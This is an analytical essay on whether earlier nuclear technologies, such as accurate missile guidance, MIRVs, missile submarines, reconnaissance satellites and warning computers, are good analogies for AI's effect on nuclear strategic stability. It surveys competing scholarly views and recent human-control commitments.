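# Earlier Nuclear Technologies as Analogies for AI's Effect on Strategic Stability

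## Nuclear deterrence, second strikes and the uses proposed for AI

Strategic stability is a condition in which nuclear rivals have little incentive to strike first in a crisis or to race for arms in peacetime. Since the late 1950s analysts have judged new weapons and sensors largely by whether they strengthen or weaken it, and they now judge artificial intelligence (AI) the same way. Because AI has almost no public track record in nuclear forces, analysts often compare it with older technologies that have one: accurate missile guidance, missiles with several warheads, missile submarines, reconnaissance satellites and early warning computers. These comparisons support different conclusions, but nearly all of them rely on the same theory of deterrence, which American strategists developed mostly between the mid-1950s and mid-1960s.

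### Deterrence and the second strike

In deterrence by retaliation, state A refrains from attacking state B because it expects B to answer with nuclear weapons and do damage that would outweigh anything A could gain. B's threat deters A only if B can still carry it out after A has attacked. Strategists therefore distinguish between a first strike, a nuclear attack meant to destroy the enemy's nuclear forces before the enemy can use them, and a second strike, which is retaliation by the forces that survive.

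The size of an arsenal is therefore only a partial guide to how well it deters. A thousand warheads kept at a handful of airfields may deter less than a hundred that the attacker cannot find. Besides the warheads, someone with the authority to order their use must survive, and the order must reach the crews. Command posts and communication links are thus part of a second-strike force. They are also among the targets of counterforce, which means targeting an enemy's nuclear forces and their command rather than its cities. A disarming first strike requires counterforce weapons, but states also want them for other purposes, such as limiting the damage to themselves in a war that has already begun.

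### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling used the example of a burglary to explain why vulnerable forces might lead to a war that nobody wants. A householder hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both may prefer that the burglar leave quietly. Yet each may shoot because the other might, and each knows that the other is thinking the same way.

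Simple arithmetic shows why a first strike is more attractive when the enemy's missiles are vulnerable. Let a state's loss be zero if there is no war, *F* if it strikes first and *S* if the enemy does, with *S* larger than *F*. If its leaders put the probability of an enemy attack at *p*, their expected loss is *pS* if they wait and *F* if they strike, so striking looks better once *p* exceeds *F*/*S*. Suppose *S* is 100. If a first strike would destroy most of the enemy's missiles, *F* might be 20, and striking would look better once leaders thought an attack more than 20% likely. If most of the missiles would survive, *F* might be 95, and leaders would have to be almost certain of an attack before striking first made sense.

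The probability *p* also depends on the enemy's own fears. If A's leaders believe that B is growing nervous, they have reason to raise their estimate of *p*, and B's leaders can see this. When both sides' forces are vulnerable, a modest scare can become a serious one. Each side should therefore want the other's retaliatory forces to be safe.

*Strategic Stability and Its Limits* (Gavin, 2026) traces the influence of this idea, which owed much to Albert Wohlstetter's paper "The Delicate Balance of Terror". The idea arguably supplied the reasoning behind the 1972 treaty limiting missile defenses and the strategic arms agreements that followed. Under that reasoning, neither government would gain by striking first if each country's population stayed exposed to retaliation and its retaliatory forces stayed safe. Strategists call this arrangement mutual vulnerability.

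The arithmetic assumes leaders who calculate and leaves out the political quarrels that lead states into crises. Scholars still dispute whether vulnerable forces cause wars. Schelling's advice also did not always aim at stability. Gavin recounts that in July 1961 President Kennedy read a Schelling memo on the Berlin crisis, which argued that the purpose of any nuclear use should be to raise the risk facing Moscow. Gavin takes the memo to imply readiness for a demonstration strike on Soviet soil. Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official, saw that the Soviets might answer three weapons with six, and the Americans six with twelve, until one side decided to use the advantage of a full first strike. Washington wanted to protect West Berlin, deep inside East Germany, and fully accepting mutual vulnerability would have made that harder. A government may therefore have deliberately sought a technology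 that threatens the other side's forces, even if the theory advises against it.

### Crisis stability and arms-race stability

Crisis stability is the part of strategic stability that concerns the incentive to strike first when war seems near. Arms-race stability concerns the incentive to build more or better weapons in peacetime. A weapon can improve one and weaken the other. One example is the Soviet SS-25, a road-mobile missile that entered service in 1985. An attacker could not easily target a moving launcher, so the missile gave Soviet leaders less reason to fire early in a crisis. But it was also hard to count, and a rival unsure how many such missiles exist has a reason to build extra weapons of its own. For several years in the 1980s the United States proposed a ban on mobile intercontinental missiles, arguing in part that it could not verify a limit on them.

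Authors do not always specify which of the two they mean. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Trinkunas and Lin, 2026) defines strategic stability as mutual deterrence without a rational incentive to escalate to nuclear use during a conflict, which leaves out the peacetime arms race. Gavin cites the physicist James Acton's observation that advocates of strategic stability have never settled on one definition. Old predictions are harder to check as a result, because a forecast that some weapon would be "destabilizing" could mean that it would make a first strike more tempting, or only that the other side would build one too.

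### Five earlier technologies

Missile guidance became accurate gradually. The first American intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM, a missile launched from a silo or a mobile launcher on land) went on alert in 1959 and could easily miss by a kilometer or more. The MX missile, in service from 1986, had a circular error probable (CEP) of roughly 100 meters, meaning that half its warheads should land within that distance of the aim point.

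Multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile send several warheads to separate targets, entered American service in 1970 and Soviet service in the mid-1970s.

The first American patrol by a nuclear-powered submarine carrying ballistic missiles (SSBN) began in November 1960.

Reconnaissance satellites date from August 1960, when the United States recovered the first film from its Corona program.

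Early warning computers came into use in 1958 with SAGE, an American network that combined radar data on approaching bombers. A system of radars and computers for detecting missiles followed in 1960.

Better guidance and MIRVs made missiles more effective at destroying other missiles. Submarines made missiles harder to find. Satellites and warning computers changed what leaders knew about the enemy and how soon they knew it. The proposed uses of AI involve all these functions, which is partly why people disagree about which precedent to use.

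### Where AI enters nuclear forces

Early warning is the most obvious place to use AI. An ICBM takes about half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia, and within that time satellites must detect the launch, radars must confirm it and officers must decide what to tell their leaders. American warning systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible launches (Agahi 2026, *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*). AI could change how these systems process and check that information and how they present the results. The stakes are highest for a state that plans to launch on warning, firing its missiles after sensors report an attack but before enemy warheads land.

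In intelligence analysis and tracking, AI would search images and signals for things that human analysts miss or find too late. The worry is that it could help locate nuclear forces that survive by hiding. Trinkunas and Lin describe a combination of widespread sensors, AI that processes the data, and fast, precise conventional weapons that could put mobile missiles and SSBNs at "some additional risk", though only if all three were in place. This differs from the older fear of a first strike because the attacker might use only conventional weapons, betting that the victim would hesitate to reply with nuclear ones. Foreseeing this, the victim might adopt launch on warning or lower its threshold for nuclear use, and either change would make a crisis more dangerous even if nobody attempted the attack.

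Decision-support software summarizes a situation for commanders or suggests options. Trinkunas and Lin write that good analysis could help leaders distinguish real signals from noise in a crisis and avoid a misjudgment, but they also note that such software can produce fabricated facts. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt, increases the danger.

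Finally, planning covers the choice of targets and the matching of weapons to them. In the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), its director, Daryl Kimball, quotes a 2021 US government commission on AI to show how AI may change this work. At present, data usually pass from a sensor through a series of people to a weapon. The commission expected AI to automate some of these steps and later to link many sensors and weapons in a web. It was describing combat in general, both nuclear and conventional. Kimball fears that the added speed would reduce human oversight of both the final decision and the plans behind it.

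The details are secret and official statements are broad, so it is hard to establish how far any of this has gone. Kimball quotes the head of US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, as saying in March 2026 that AI and machine learning are "now integral" to the command's mission, where they help to interpret large streams of data. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, however, Scharre and Depp (2026) judge that nuclear uses are clearly a lower priority at the Pentagon than planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, though work continues on some nuclear applications, such as AI for the cybersecurity of nuclear command networks. AI has supported intelligence analysis and planning in recent American operations in Iran.

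The two accounts are compatible. A command can rely on AI to read its data while the department above it focuses mostly on other things, and the commander was describing progress on a departmental initiative for an "AI-first" workforce, a setting that encourages enthusiasm. Neither account shows that AI now helps to decide whether a missile warning is real. Isabelle Williams's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (Nuclear Threat Initiative, 2026) describes broader adoption across the nuclear enterprise, including in intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support, but its concrete examples come from conventional fighting in Ukraine and Iran. As of late 2026, the public evidence supports only the conclusion that AI has reached the work surrounding nuclear decisions, at least in the United States.

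### What states have said about human control

The declared policies deal mainly with the decision to use nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France stated that they would keep humans in control of all actions critical to informing and carrying out such decisions. China made a narrower commitment on November 16, 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima. They agreed that any decision to use nuclear weapons must stay under human control, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). In the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Biden's national security adviser called this the first such statement by the two countries. The newspaper Dawn reported that China's official summary made the same point about human control.

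The statement covers only the decision itself, not the warning, analysis and planning that come before it, which is where AI is actually being introduced. Williams doubts that human control means much if the person in charge depends on AI assessments or has too little time to do anything but trust them. The statement also has no legal force. Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, observes that governments have found it fairly easy to disavow an algorithm that launches weapons on its own, but have made no formal commitment to renounce one.

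A second understanding followed in November 2026, after President Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports US treasury secretary Scott Bessent as saying the two had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human being involved. This covers more than the 2024 statement because it extends to conventional war, but it is also vaguer, since "involved" could describe anything from a considered choice to a click. Bessent's reported remarks did not mention nuclear weapons. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither government has explained how the arrangement will work.

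### After New START

These promises come as the older system of arms control has largely stopped working. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads and expired on February 5, 2026 without a successor. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. After the six months, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Moscow had offered to keep the limits and that Washington had refused a dialogue under current conditions. Without the cap, either country can put more warheads on its existing missiles.

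China's buildup was one of the obstacles to extending the treaty, according to Perry World House, which refers to three nuclear "peers". That term somewhat overstates China's arsenal. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated China's stockpile in early 2025 at about 600 warheads, against some 3,700 for the United States and 4,300 for Russia, though China's was growing fastest. The leaders of all three countries met on November 19, 2026, in what the Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold first-ever three-way talks* (2026) called their first three-way meeting. Their joint text, Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), repeats that a nuclear war cannot be won and promises a dialogue on nuclear risks. It sets no limits on weapons and does not mention AI.

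Schelling's example of a householder and a burglar has only two parties. With three powers, a force large enough to survive a first strike and still deter two opponents at once will look to each opponent like more than is needed to retaliate against it alone.

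## The main views on which earlier technology AI resembles

Analysts disagree about which earlier technology, if any, is a good guide to AI's effect on nuclear risk. Some expect AI to make an enemy's retaliatory forces more vulnerable, as accurate guidance and MIRVs did to missile silos. Others expect it to inform and calm governments, as they think reconnaissance satellites did. Still others expect it to mislead operators who trust it too much, as warning computers sometimes did. The political scientist Matthew Kroenig argues that a government's aims matter more than its technology. Others doubt that AI has any useful predecessor.

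Few writers hold only one of these positions. Michael Depp and Paul Scharre warn about people trusting machines too much, but they also think AI could improve early warning. Herbert Lin, a cyber policy specialist at Stanford, has written about both the benefits of AI for nuclear forces and how it could start a war. The arguments are still easier to compare when the premises of each are laid out separately, because each argument depends on a different claim about the past.

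### AI as a threat to hidden forces

Geist and Lohn (2018), in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, described how AI might threaten the forces that states rely on for a second strike. Their paper followed three workshops that the RAND Corporation, an American research organization, held for nuclear and AI specialists in 2017. Their counterforce argument has five steps:

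1. A state can deter a nuclear attack only if enough of its forces would survive one.
2. More accurate missiles made silos vulnerable, so the United States, Russia and China put weapons on submarines and mobile launchers, which survive because an attacker does not know where they are.
3. AI can help an attacker find them by recognizing launchers in images, combining data from many sensors and steering weapons in the last stage of flight.
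4. A government that fears for its hidden forces cannot rely on its rival's good intentions, because it has no way to be sure of them.
5. The fearful government will therefore build more weapons, prepare to launch on warning or consider striking first.

One view compares AI to accurate guidance and MIRVs, which together let an attacker hope to destroy more missiles in their silos than it fired. Mobile missiles and submarines avoided this threat by hiding. If AI can find them, they will be about as exposed as silos are now.

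By this argument, AI could do harm even if it doesn't work well. Geist and Lohn write that rivals' perceptions of a tracking system matter at least as much as its real performance, and that a nearly effective system might be more dangerous than one that already works. Their example is a mobile launcher. Even if an attacker knows exactly where it is, it can drive away while the warhead is in flight. At 60 kilometers an hour, it could be anywhere within 10 kilometers after ten minutes. In RAND's model, covering one launcher with missiles that take ten minutes to arrive would require three 475-kiloton warheads or five 100-kiloton ones. An attack with cruise missiles fired from nearby would require only one or two warheads, and from a few minutes away even conventional weapons might be enough.

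An attacker would therefore have to bring its forces close, where the defender could see them, and its opportunity to strike might last only minutes. The attacker would be tempted to act before the opportunity passed, and the defender would be tempted to fire before it lost its missiles. Geist and Lohn add that the two states might avoid this by agreeing not to base such weapons within a certain distance of the launchers.

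The workshop participants disagreed about whether AI could do the tracking. One group, mostly nuclear specialists, concluded that it could. Another, which included a prominent expert on generating realistic fake data, expected states to use such data to deceive an enemy's AI. Geist and Lohn named three camps. "Complacents" thought the technical problem was too hard for AI to matter much. "Alarmists" thought AI would upset the nuclear balance, and that the mere belief that it worked could be enough to upset it. "Subversionists" stressed how easily an enemy could fool AI. This weakness might restore a defender's confidence or encourage an attacker who hoped to evade a warning system.

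Some of the supporting evidence predates modern AI. In the late 1980s, an American project called the Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment tried to use the AI of its day to turn reconnaissance data into plans for attacking Soviet mobile missiles with crewed B-2 bombers. Russia's later behavior also fits the argument. Moscow once planned to scrap its large silo-based missiles and rely on mobile ones. Geist and Lohn think that it returned to a large silo missile with MIRVs, the Sarmat, partly because it feared for its mobile missiles, even though it might have to launch the Sarmat during an attack or lose it. They also interpret Russia's nuclear-armed underwater drone, then called Status-6 and now Poseidon, as a response to American counterforce weapons and missile defenses.

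In *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Warfare* (2020), James Johnson doubts that AI would transform the nuclear balance by itself. He argues that it would reinforce weapons, especially conventional ones, that already threaten nuclear forces, and would speed up fighting until commanders could no longer control it. In his example, a war between the United States and China, American forces would have a strong incentive to attack China's mobile missiles and their command systems, some of which probably also serve conventional forces. Beijing might take these attacks for the start of a nuclear first strike.

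Inadvertent escalation results from deliberate acts that have an unintended effect on the enemy. Johnson (2021), in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, developed the idea using a framework from the political scientist Barry Posen, who attributed such escalation to three causes: defensive measures that look offensive to the other side, the confusion of war, and military doctrines that favor attack. Johnson argues that AI could worsen these causes and create shortcuts from conventional fighting to nuclear use.

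More recent writers have extended the argument beyond missile tracking. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024) argues that autonomous weapons and decision-support software both create new routes to nuclear escalation and arms racing. In the association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball warns that autonomous weapons with AI-generated targeting plans could hit nuclear infrastructure and provoke nuclear retaliation.

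### AI as a source of information and time

The more hopeful argument has had fewer defenders. Lin (2025) searched for works since 2022 on AI and nuclear weapons, found several hundred, and judged the prevailing opinion in them to be mostly negative. Jessica Cox and Heather Williams had taken the opposite side in 2021 in *The Unavoidable Technology*, an article whose subtitle announces that AI can strengthen nuclear stability. The information argument combines points from several authors:

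1. A nuclear war could begin by mistake, because leaders misread an event or had too little time to check it.
2. AI could detect and interpret a possible launch faster than people can, and perhaps more reliably.
3. The missile's flight time does not change, so any minutes saved on detection go to the people who must decide.
4. Better intelligence would also make it harder to prepare an attack in secret, and easier to see that a rival was not preparing one.
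5. Armed forces want equipment that works, and leaders want to keep control of nuclear weapons, so they will test AI carefully and limit what it may do.
6. AI would therefore make a mistaken or fearful first strike less likely.

Some compare AI to the reconnaissance satellite. Satellites let Washington count Soviet missiles when it had previously had to guess their number. They later served as national technical means, the remote sensors a state uses to check that another is keeping an arms agreement without entering its territory. Those who make this comparison expect AI to improve warning and intelligence in a similar way, so that leaders can see what a rival is doing and have less reason to assume the worst.

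Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, gives the clearest account of the time premise, although he does not commit to the conclusion. Michael Horowitz, who directs Perry World House and was a Pentagon official from 2022 to 2024, borrows Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive judgment and slower deliberation. People under pressure rely more on intuition, so quicker detection could leave more time for deliberation when it matters most. If a warning center needs ten minutes to assess a missile that will land in thirty, cutting the assessment to four minutes would raise the time left for a decision from twenty minutes to twenty-six.

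Horowitz also presents the case for the fifth premise. Many predictions of disaster assume that armed forces will fully automate early warning, but doing so would take away the control over escalation that leaders most want to keep. Doubts about whether AI can be validated in critical systems have already slowed the American military's adoption of it. Human operators also make errors when they are tired, angry or poorly trained, and software might prevent some of those errors.

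Geist and Lohn describe a more ambitious possibility. If better intelligence reassured allies, the United States could protect them with a smaller arsenal, which would in turn reassure its rivals. For this to work, they say, all sides must have equally good intelligence (or the weaker one will feel exposed), their intentions must really be benign, and officials' confidence in the system must be justified. Johnson considers this combination improbable in a world of dissatisfied nuclear powers. Geist and Lohn also raise the idea of sharing an AI adviser's algorithm with the adversary, so that each side would know what the other might treat as grounds for escalation. An adversary could use that knowledge to prevent a miscalculation, or to act as aggressively as it could without triggering escalation.

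Recent defenders propose more limited uses of AI. Messmer (2025), of the British research institute Chatham House, argues in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* that AI in early warning systems could help prevent escalation if governments understood its risks better. Robert Peters (2026), of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, argues in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* that the Pentagon should use AI, including language models, to study how a conflict might escalate. He opposes using it in launch decisions, where he thinks the risks of reducing human involvement probably outweigh the benefits.

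### AI as another fallible warning computer

The same uses of AI in early warning alarm people who remember what warning computers did. Depp and Scharre (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, base much of their case on how people behave when they supervise machines. With some additions from Horowitz and from Geist and Lohn, the automation argument is as follows:

1. Warning computers have reported attacks that were not happening, and people caught the errors by using knowledge that the machine lacked, as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did in 1983.
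2. Nobody has data from a real nuclear exchange, so developers would have to train a warning AI on simulations, which may omit the situation that eventually occurs.
3. People who supervise automated systems are prone to automation bias.
4. A person who has watched a machine work correctly for hours cannot be expected to notice a rare failure and take over within minutes.
5. A rule that a human must approve every decision will therefore fail to stop some of the errors it is meant to stop.

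The precedents are the American and Soviet warning systems of the Cold War, but these only partly fit the argument because people caught the false alarms. Depp and Scharre must also show that today's operators would be less likely to catch such errors, and they use examples from outside nuclear forces to support this. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air defense batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. Humans were in the loop both times, but they did not fully understand the highly automated system they were supposed to control. Depp and Scharre also mention the crashes of an Air France airliner in 2009 and two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft in 2018 and 2019, in which pilots and automation interacted badly.

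Experiments on automation bias support the third premise. Horowitz cites work by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which people monitored a system with or without a very reliable but imperfect automated aid, and those without the aid did better. Those with the aid missed events that it failed to point out, and they followed its advice even when their training and other fully reliable indicators contradicted it. Greater reliability may not solve the problem, because an aid that seldom fails gives its users little reason to check it.

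Small design choices could have large effects. Depp and Scharre give the example of an algorithm that detects signs of a missile being fueled. An analyst who sees "fueling" on the screen may look for more information, while one who sees "preparing to launch" may pass that conclusion on. They also ask how much of the underlying data a human should have to examine, and whether the United States should require two independent AI systems to agree. It already requires two kinds of sensor, such as satellites and radars, to confirm a missile attack.

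An enemy could also exploit the errors. Geist and Lohn point out that an AI can misclassify an image because of changes too small for a person to notice. An attacker might strike because it believed it had found a pattern of launches that the other side's AI would treat as harmless. Johnson adds that human errors seldom repeat in the same form, whereas many copies of an AI system could fail at the same time and keep failing.

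Depp and Scharre still think AI in nuclear operations could improve detection and make second-strike forces more resilient, if its designers gave suitable tasks to people and machines. But they oppose "dead hand" systems that could pass on or carry out a launch order after leaders die, and nuclear weapons on drones that can return from patrol. In their June 2026 reassessment, they see modest progress toward agreement among nuclear states on human control. They call China's 2024 commitment a valuable first step, but say much remains to be done.

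Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, extend the psychological argument. They write that current AI systems could amplify people's cognitive blind spots, speed up escalation and flood leaders with information during a crisis. This challenges the hope that more information will calm a crisis, since leaders can receive more than they can use.

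### Politics before technology

All three arguments ask what a technology would do to any nuclear state that had it, or whose rival had it. Kroenig (2021), in *Will Emerging Technology Cause Nuclear War?*, objects that no such generic state exists. Technology, in Kroenig's comparison, is like fire, which serves both bakers and arsonists. Kroenig's own argument begins with what particular governments want:

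1. Governments mostly use new technology to pursue aims they already have.
2. The United States and its allies benefit from the existing international order and wish to preserve it, while Russia and China wish to change it.
3. A technological advantage for the United States would therefore mainly help it to deter attacks, whereas an advantage for Russia or China might tempt it to seize territory from a neighbor.
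4. If the victim were an American ally or partner, the United States would probably, or at least possibly, intervene, and the war could become nuclear.
5. The effect of AI on nuclear risk therefore depends mainly on who gains an advantage from it.

Kroenig's historical evidence is more about how states behaved than how weapons performed. According to the International Crisis Behavior Project, a dataset that Kroenig cites, the Soviet Union initiated 13 of its 17 Cold War crises with nuclear-armed opponents. After the Cold War, the United States had a large military lead but did not attack its nuclear-armed great-power rivals or their allies. Kroenig expects AI to follow the same pattern. AI could also be dangerous without affecting nuclear forces, for example if cheap drones helped China invade Taiwan.

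The article also disputes the theory behind the counterforce argument, which is that leaders who expect to lose their weapons will use them first. Strategists call this situation "use it or lose it". Kroenig considers it a false dilemma because leaders in a crisis have other choices, all less risky and less damaging than deliberately starting a nuclear war.

The earlier example, in which a first strike against a vulnerable enemy force had an expected loss of 20, can illustrate the objection. If a concession with a loss of 5 would end the crisis, conceding is better than striking, however likely an enemy attack is. A first strike becomes attractive only if the concession would bring a loss greater than 20 or fail to stop the enemy.

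Kroenig also questions whether equality between rivals is safer than superiority. Many scholars of war use a bargaining model, in which rivals fight because they disagree about who would win or how determined each side is. If they agreed, they could settle on roughly the outcome a war would produce without fighting one. Kroenig argues that a nearly equal balance of power leaves more room for such disagreement, so clear nuclear superiority may be more stable than parity. This conflicts with the doctrine of mutual vulnerability.

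Analysts who regard the technology itself as the danger tend to favor restraint by everyone, whereas Kroenig wants democracies to invest more in AI and other new technologies, deny them to Russia and China, and use arms control to preserve the present distribution of power. Like Kroenig, Johnson draws on bargaining theories and holds that technology causes wars through its political effects. But Johnson thinks the danger lies in how each side perceives the balance of power, and that these perceptions could lead to war even between states that only want to protect what they have.

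### AI as a technology without a useful predecessor

Some writers think all these comparisons mislead. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026), Rebecca Gibbons argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. She criticizes the comparison between AI and the atomic bomb, not the ones with guidance or satellites, but similar doubts can extend to those. Participants in the 2017 workshop seemed to agree that AI and nuclear technology were too different for governments to restrain military AI by copying the laws and norms against nuclear proliferation.

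A general argument from novelty might have these premises:

1. A historical comparison is useful only if the new technology works through the same mechanism as the old one.
2. Each earlier technology had a fairly narrow function, while AI could enter warning, intelligence, targeting, advice and cyber operations all at once.
3. AI can also improve much faster than a state can replace its missiles or submarines, so rivals may not have the years that they once had to adapt.
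4. Sufficiently capable AI might let one state overpower all others, which no guidance system or satellite could do.
5. The record of earlier technologies therefore offers little help in predicting what AI will do.

The fourth premise is the most distinctive part of the argument. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) examines the belief that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as capable as the best humans in every cognitive field, would give its owner a "decisive strategic advantage". The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses this term for a lead large enough for complete world domination. If governments believed that a rival was close to such a lead, they would have a reason to start a preventive war while the AI was still a research program, before any weapon was deployed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum themselves doubt that the winner of a race could dominate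 everyone else, and they oppose racing.

Even the view that AI is different depends on a claim about history, because its defenders must show that the earlier technologies were narrow and slow enough for states to adjust to them, and that these limits help explain why nuclear war did not follow.

### Horowitz's attempt to reconcile the views

Horowitz thinks the optimists and pessimists could both be right, but at different times. AI's integration into nuclear forces is too recent for the evidence to show who is right, so Horowitz offers a model of how people's trust in a technology changes. The model compares how well a system works with how well its users believe it works, and divides the history of each use of AI into three periods.

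In the period of overconfidence, users believe the system is better than it is. They stop looking for mistakes and may rely on it for tasks it cannot do. Horowitz considers this the most dangerous period for strategic stability. A warning center might accept a false alarm, or a government might take risks in a crisis because it overrates its AI surveillance. Participants in Geist and Lohn's 2017 workshops similarly agreed that the greatest risks would come immediately after AI enabled a new capability.

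Accidents and disappointment can then produce a trust gap, in which users doubt the system more than they should even as it improves. Horowitz's example is the Union Army in the American Civil War, whose leading generals preferred muzzle-loading rifles to breech-loading and repeating rifles that already worked well. The delay in adopting the newer rifles probably hurt the army's performance. In early warning, officers might similarly ignore an AI system that correctly identifies an alarm as false.

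With calibration, users' beliefs about a system come to match its performance as they gain experience. They know when to rely on the system and when to check it, and the benefits that optimists expect become easier to obtain. Training can help speed this up. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn found that people with a little knowledge of AI were especially prone to overconfidence, while greater knowledge reduced it.

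Not every technology follows this sequence. Some never go through a period of inflated expectations, and an early accident can turn an organization against a technology altogether. Horowitz also allows that perfect calibration may not always be ideal, since slightly too much doubt about a reliable attack detector could protect against automation bias.

The model explains when AI is likely to be dangerous. To explain which governments will accept the danger, Horowitz looks at how confident they are in their second-strike forces. A state that is sure it could retaliate after any attack gains little from a faster but less reliable warning system, so it can wait. If a state fears losing its weapons or leaders in the first minutes of a war, it may automate while the technology is still immature. Horowitz suggests that this may help to explain American caution and Russian interest in uncrewed nuclear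 weapons, and that North Korea or Pakistan might be more tempted. He treats this as a prediction to be tested in the coming years.

This part of the model connects the counterforce argument with the automation argument. If one state's AI appears able to find another's submarines or mobile missiles, the second state loses confidence in its ability to retaliate. It then has more reason to adopt automated warning or launch procedures before they are reliable. One state's use of AI for tracking could therefore lead to AI accidents in another, even if the tracking never worked.

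Horowitz adds that authoritarian rulers who distrust their officers may prefer machines that cannot disobey, and that the likelihood of accidents depends partly on whether complex systems inevitably fail in ways their designers did not foresee. The speed of progress also matters. The danger is greatest at intermediate speeds, when systems are good enough to attract users but still have serious faults. Very slow progress would discourage armed forces from using AI, while very fast progress might fix its defects before they did much harm. Forecasts of this speed have been poor. In a 2017 survey that Horowitz cites, the average AI researcher expected AI to need about 45 years before it could do mathematical research, but it was doing so within a decade.

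The model does not resolve two of the disagreements. Horowitz limits it to AI built for specific tasks, excluding artificial general intelligence, so it cannot settle whether a far more capable system would make the old cases irrelevant. It also does not address Kroenig's argument, because a perfectly calibrated government might still use a reliable AI system to attack its neighbor.

### The questions of fact between the views

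The disagreements depend largely on what the earlier technologies did, and on which of their effects AI could reproduce:

1. Did more accurate guidance make governments more willing to strike first, or did they find other ways to protect their forces? The counterforce argument assumes that vulnerability changes behavior, which Kroenig doubts.
2. Did MIRVs increase the danger of war and speed up the arms race as their critics predicted? Either effect could have occurred without the other.
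3. Did missile submarines stay hidden despite repeated predictions that they would be found, and does AI overcome the obstacles that protected them?
4. Did reconnaissance satellites calm the arms race, or did they also help each side to choose targets? The information argument is much weaker if the same pictures served both purposes.
5. Did early warning computers raise the risk of accidental war, and what stopped their false alarms? If people stopped them, it matters whether people who work with AI would do the same.
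6. Did technology change what governments did in crises, or did they choose technologies to suit aims they already had? Caitlin Talmadge's Cold War case studies bear directly on this dispute.
7. How often did forecasts about these technologies prove correct, and how many were precise enough to check?
8. Does AI differ from the earlier technologies in ways that would break the comparisons, such as its breadth, its speed of improvement or the way it fails?

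## Does more accurate guidance make a first strike more likely?

Better guidance made missile silos, which had been fairly safe, vulnerable to attack. No government launched a first strike as a result, and there is little evidence that any came close. States responded by building more weapons and hiding some of them. AI might expose the hidden weapons. Finding them is the hard part of attacking them, and better guidance did little to help with that.

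### How a missile reaches its target

A ballistic missile's engines burn only for the first few minutes of its flight. After that its warheads coast, so where they land depends almost entirely on their position and velocity when the powered flight ends. An inertial guidance system controls both without any outside signal, so an enemy cannot jam it. Accelerometers measure the missile's acceleration in three directions, while gyroscopes track which way the accelerometers point. A computer adds up the acceleration over time to get the velocity, then adds up the velocity to get the position. It cuts off the engine when the missile is on a path that will carry the warheads to the target.

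On a 10,000-kilometer flight, a missile is traveling at about 7,200 meters per second when its engines shut off, and an error of only one meter per second moves the point of impact by about six kilometers. To land within 100 meters of its target, the missile must have the right speed to within two centimeters per second. Engineers also needed detailed maps of the earth's gravity, which accelerometers cannot sense, and the guidance system of a missile fired from a submarine needs the submarine's exact position at launch.

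The true accuracy of these missiles was secret, but public estimates of their CEP fell roughly thirtyfold in three decades:

| Missile | In service from | Approximate CEP |
|---|---|---|
| Atlas D | 1959 | 3,000 m |
| Polaris A-1 (submarine) | 1960 | 3,700 m |
| Minuteman II | 1966 | 500 m |
| Minuteman III, as first deployed | 1970 | 400 m |
| MX | 1986 | 100 m |
| Trident II (submarine) | 1990 | 100 m |

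### From accuracy to a destroyed silo

Analysts use a short formula to turn a CEP into a chance of destroying a silo. Let *R* be the lethal radius, the greatest distance at which a given explosion still destroys the silo. If misses scatter around the aim point in a bell-shaped pattern, the probability that one warhead succeeds is:

P = 1 − 0.5^((R/CEP)²)

Suppose *R* is 300 meters. With a CEP of 600 meters, the exponent is 0.25 and P is about 16%. With a CEP of 300 meters, half the warheads land close enough, so P is 50%. With a CEP of 150 meters, the exponent is 4 and P is about 94%.

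A higher explosive yield can make up for poor accuracy, but the increase has to be large. The lethal radius *R* grows with the cube root of the yield, so doubling it takes eight times the yield. Halving the CEP raises P as much as doubling *R* does. A 125-kiloton warhead with a CEP of 150 meters is therefore as likely to destroy a silo as a one-megaton warhead with a CEP of 300 meters.

The formula leaves out missiles that fail. If one in five fails, the 94% falls to 75%. The formula also assumes that misses center on the target. American crews tested their missiles over the Pacific, not over the Arctic route to the Soviet Union, and a small unknown error on the wartime route could push a whole salvo off target in the same direction. James Schlesinger, then secretary of defense, told Congress in 1974 that nobody could know what accuracy missiles would achieve in a real war.

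### What people expected of accurate missiles

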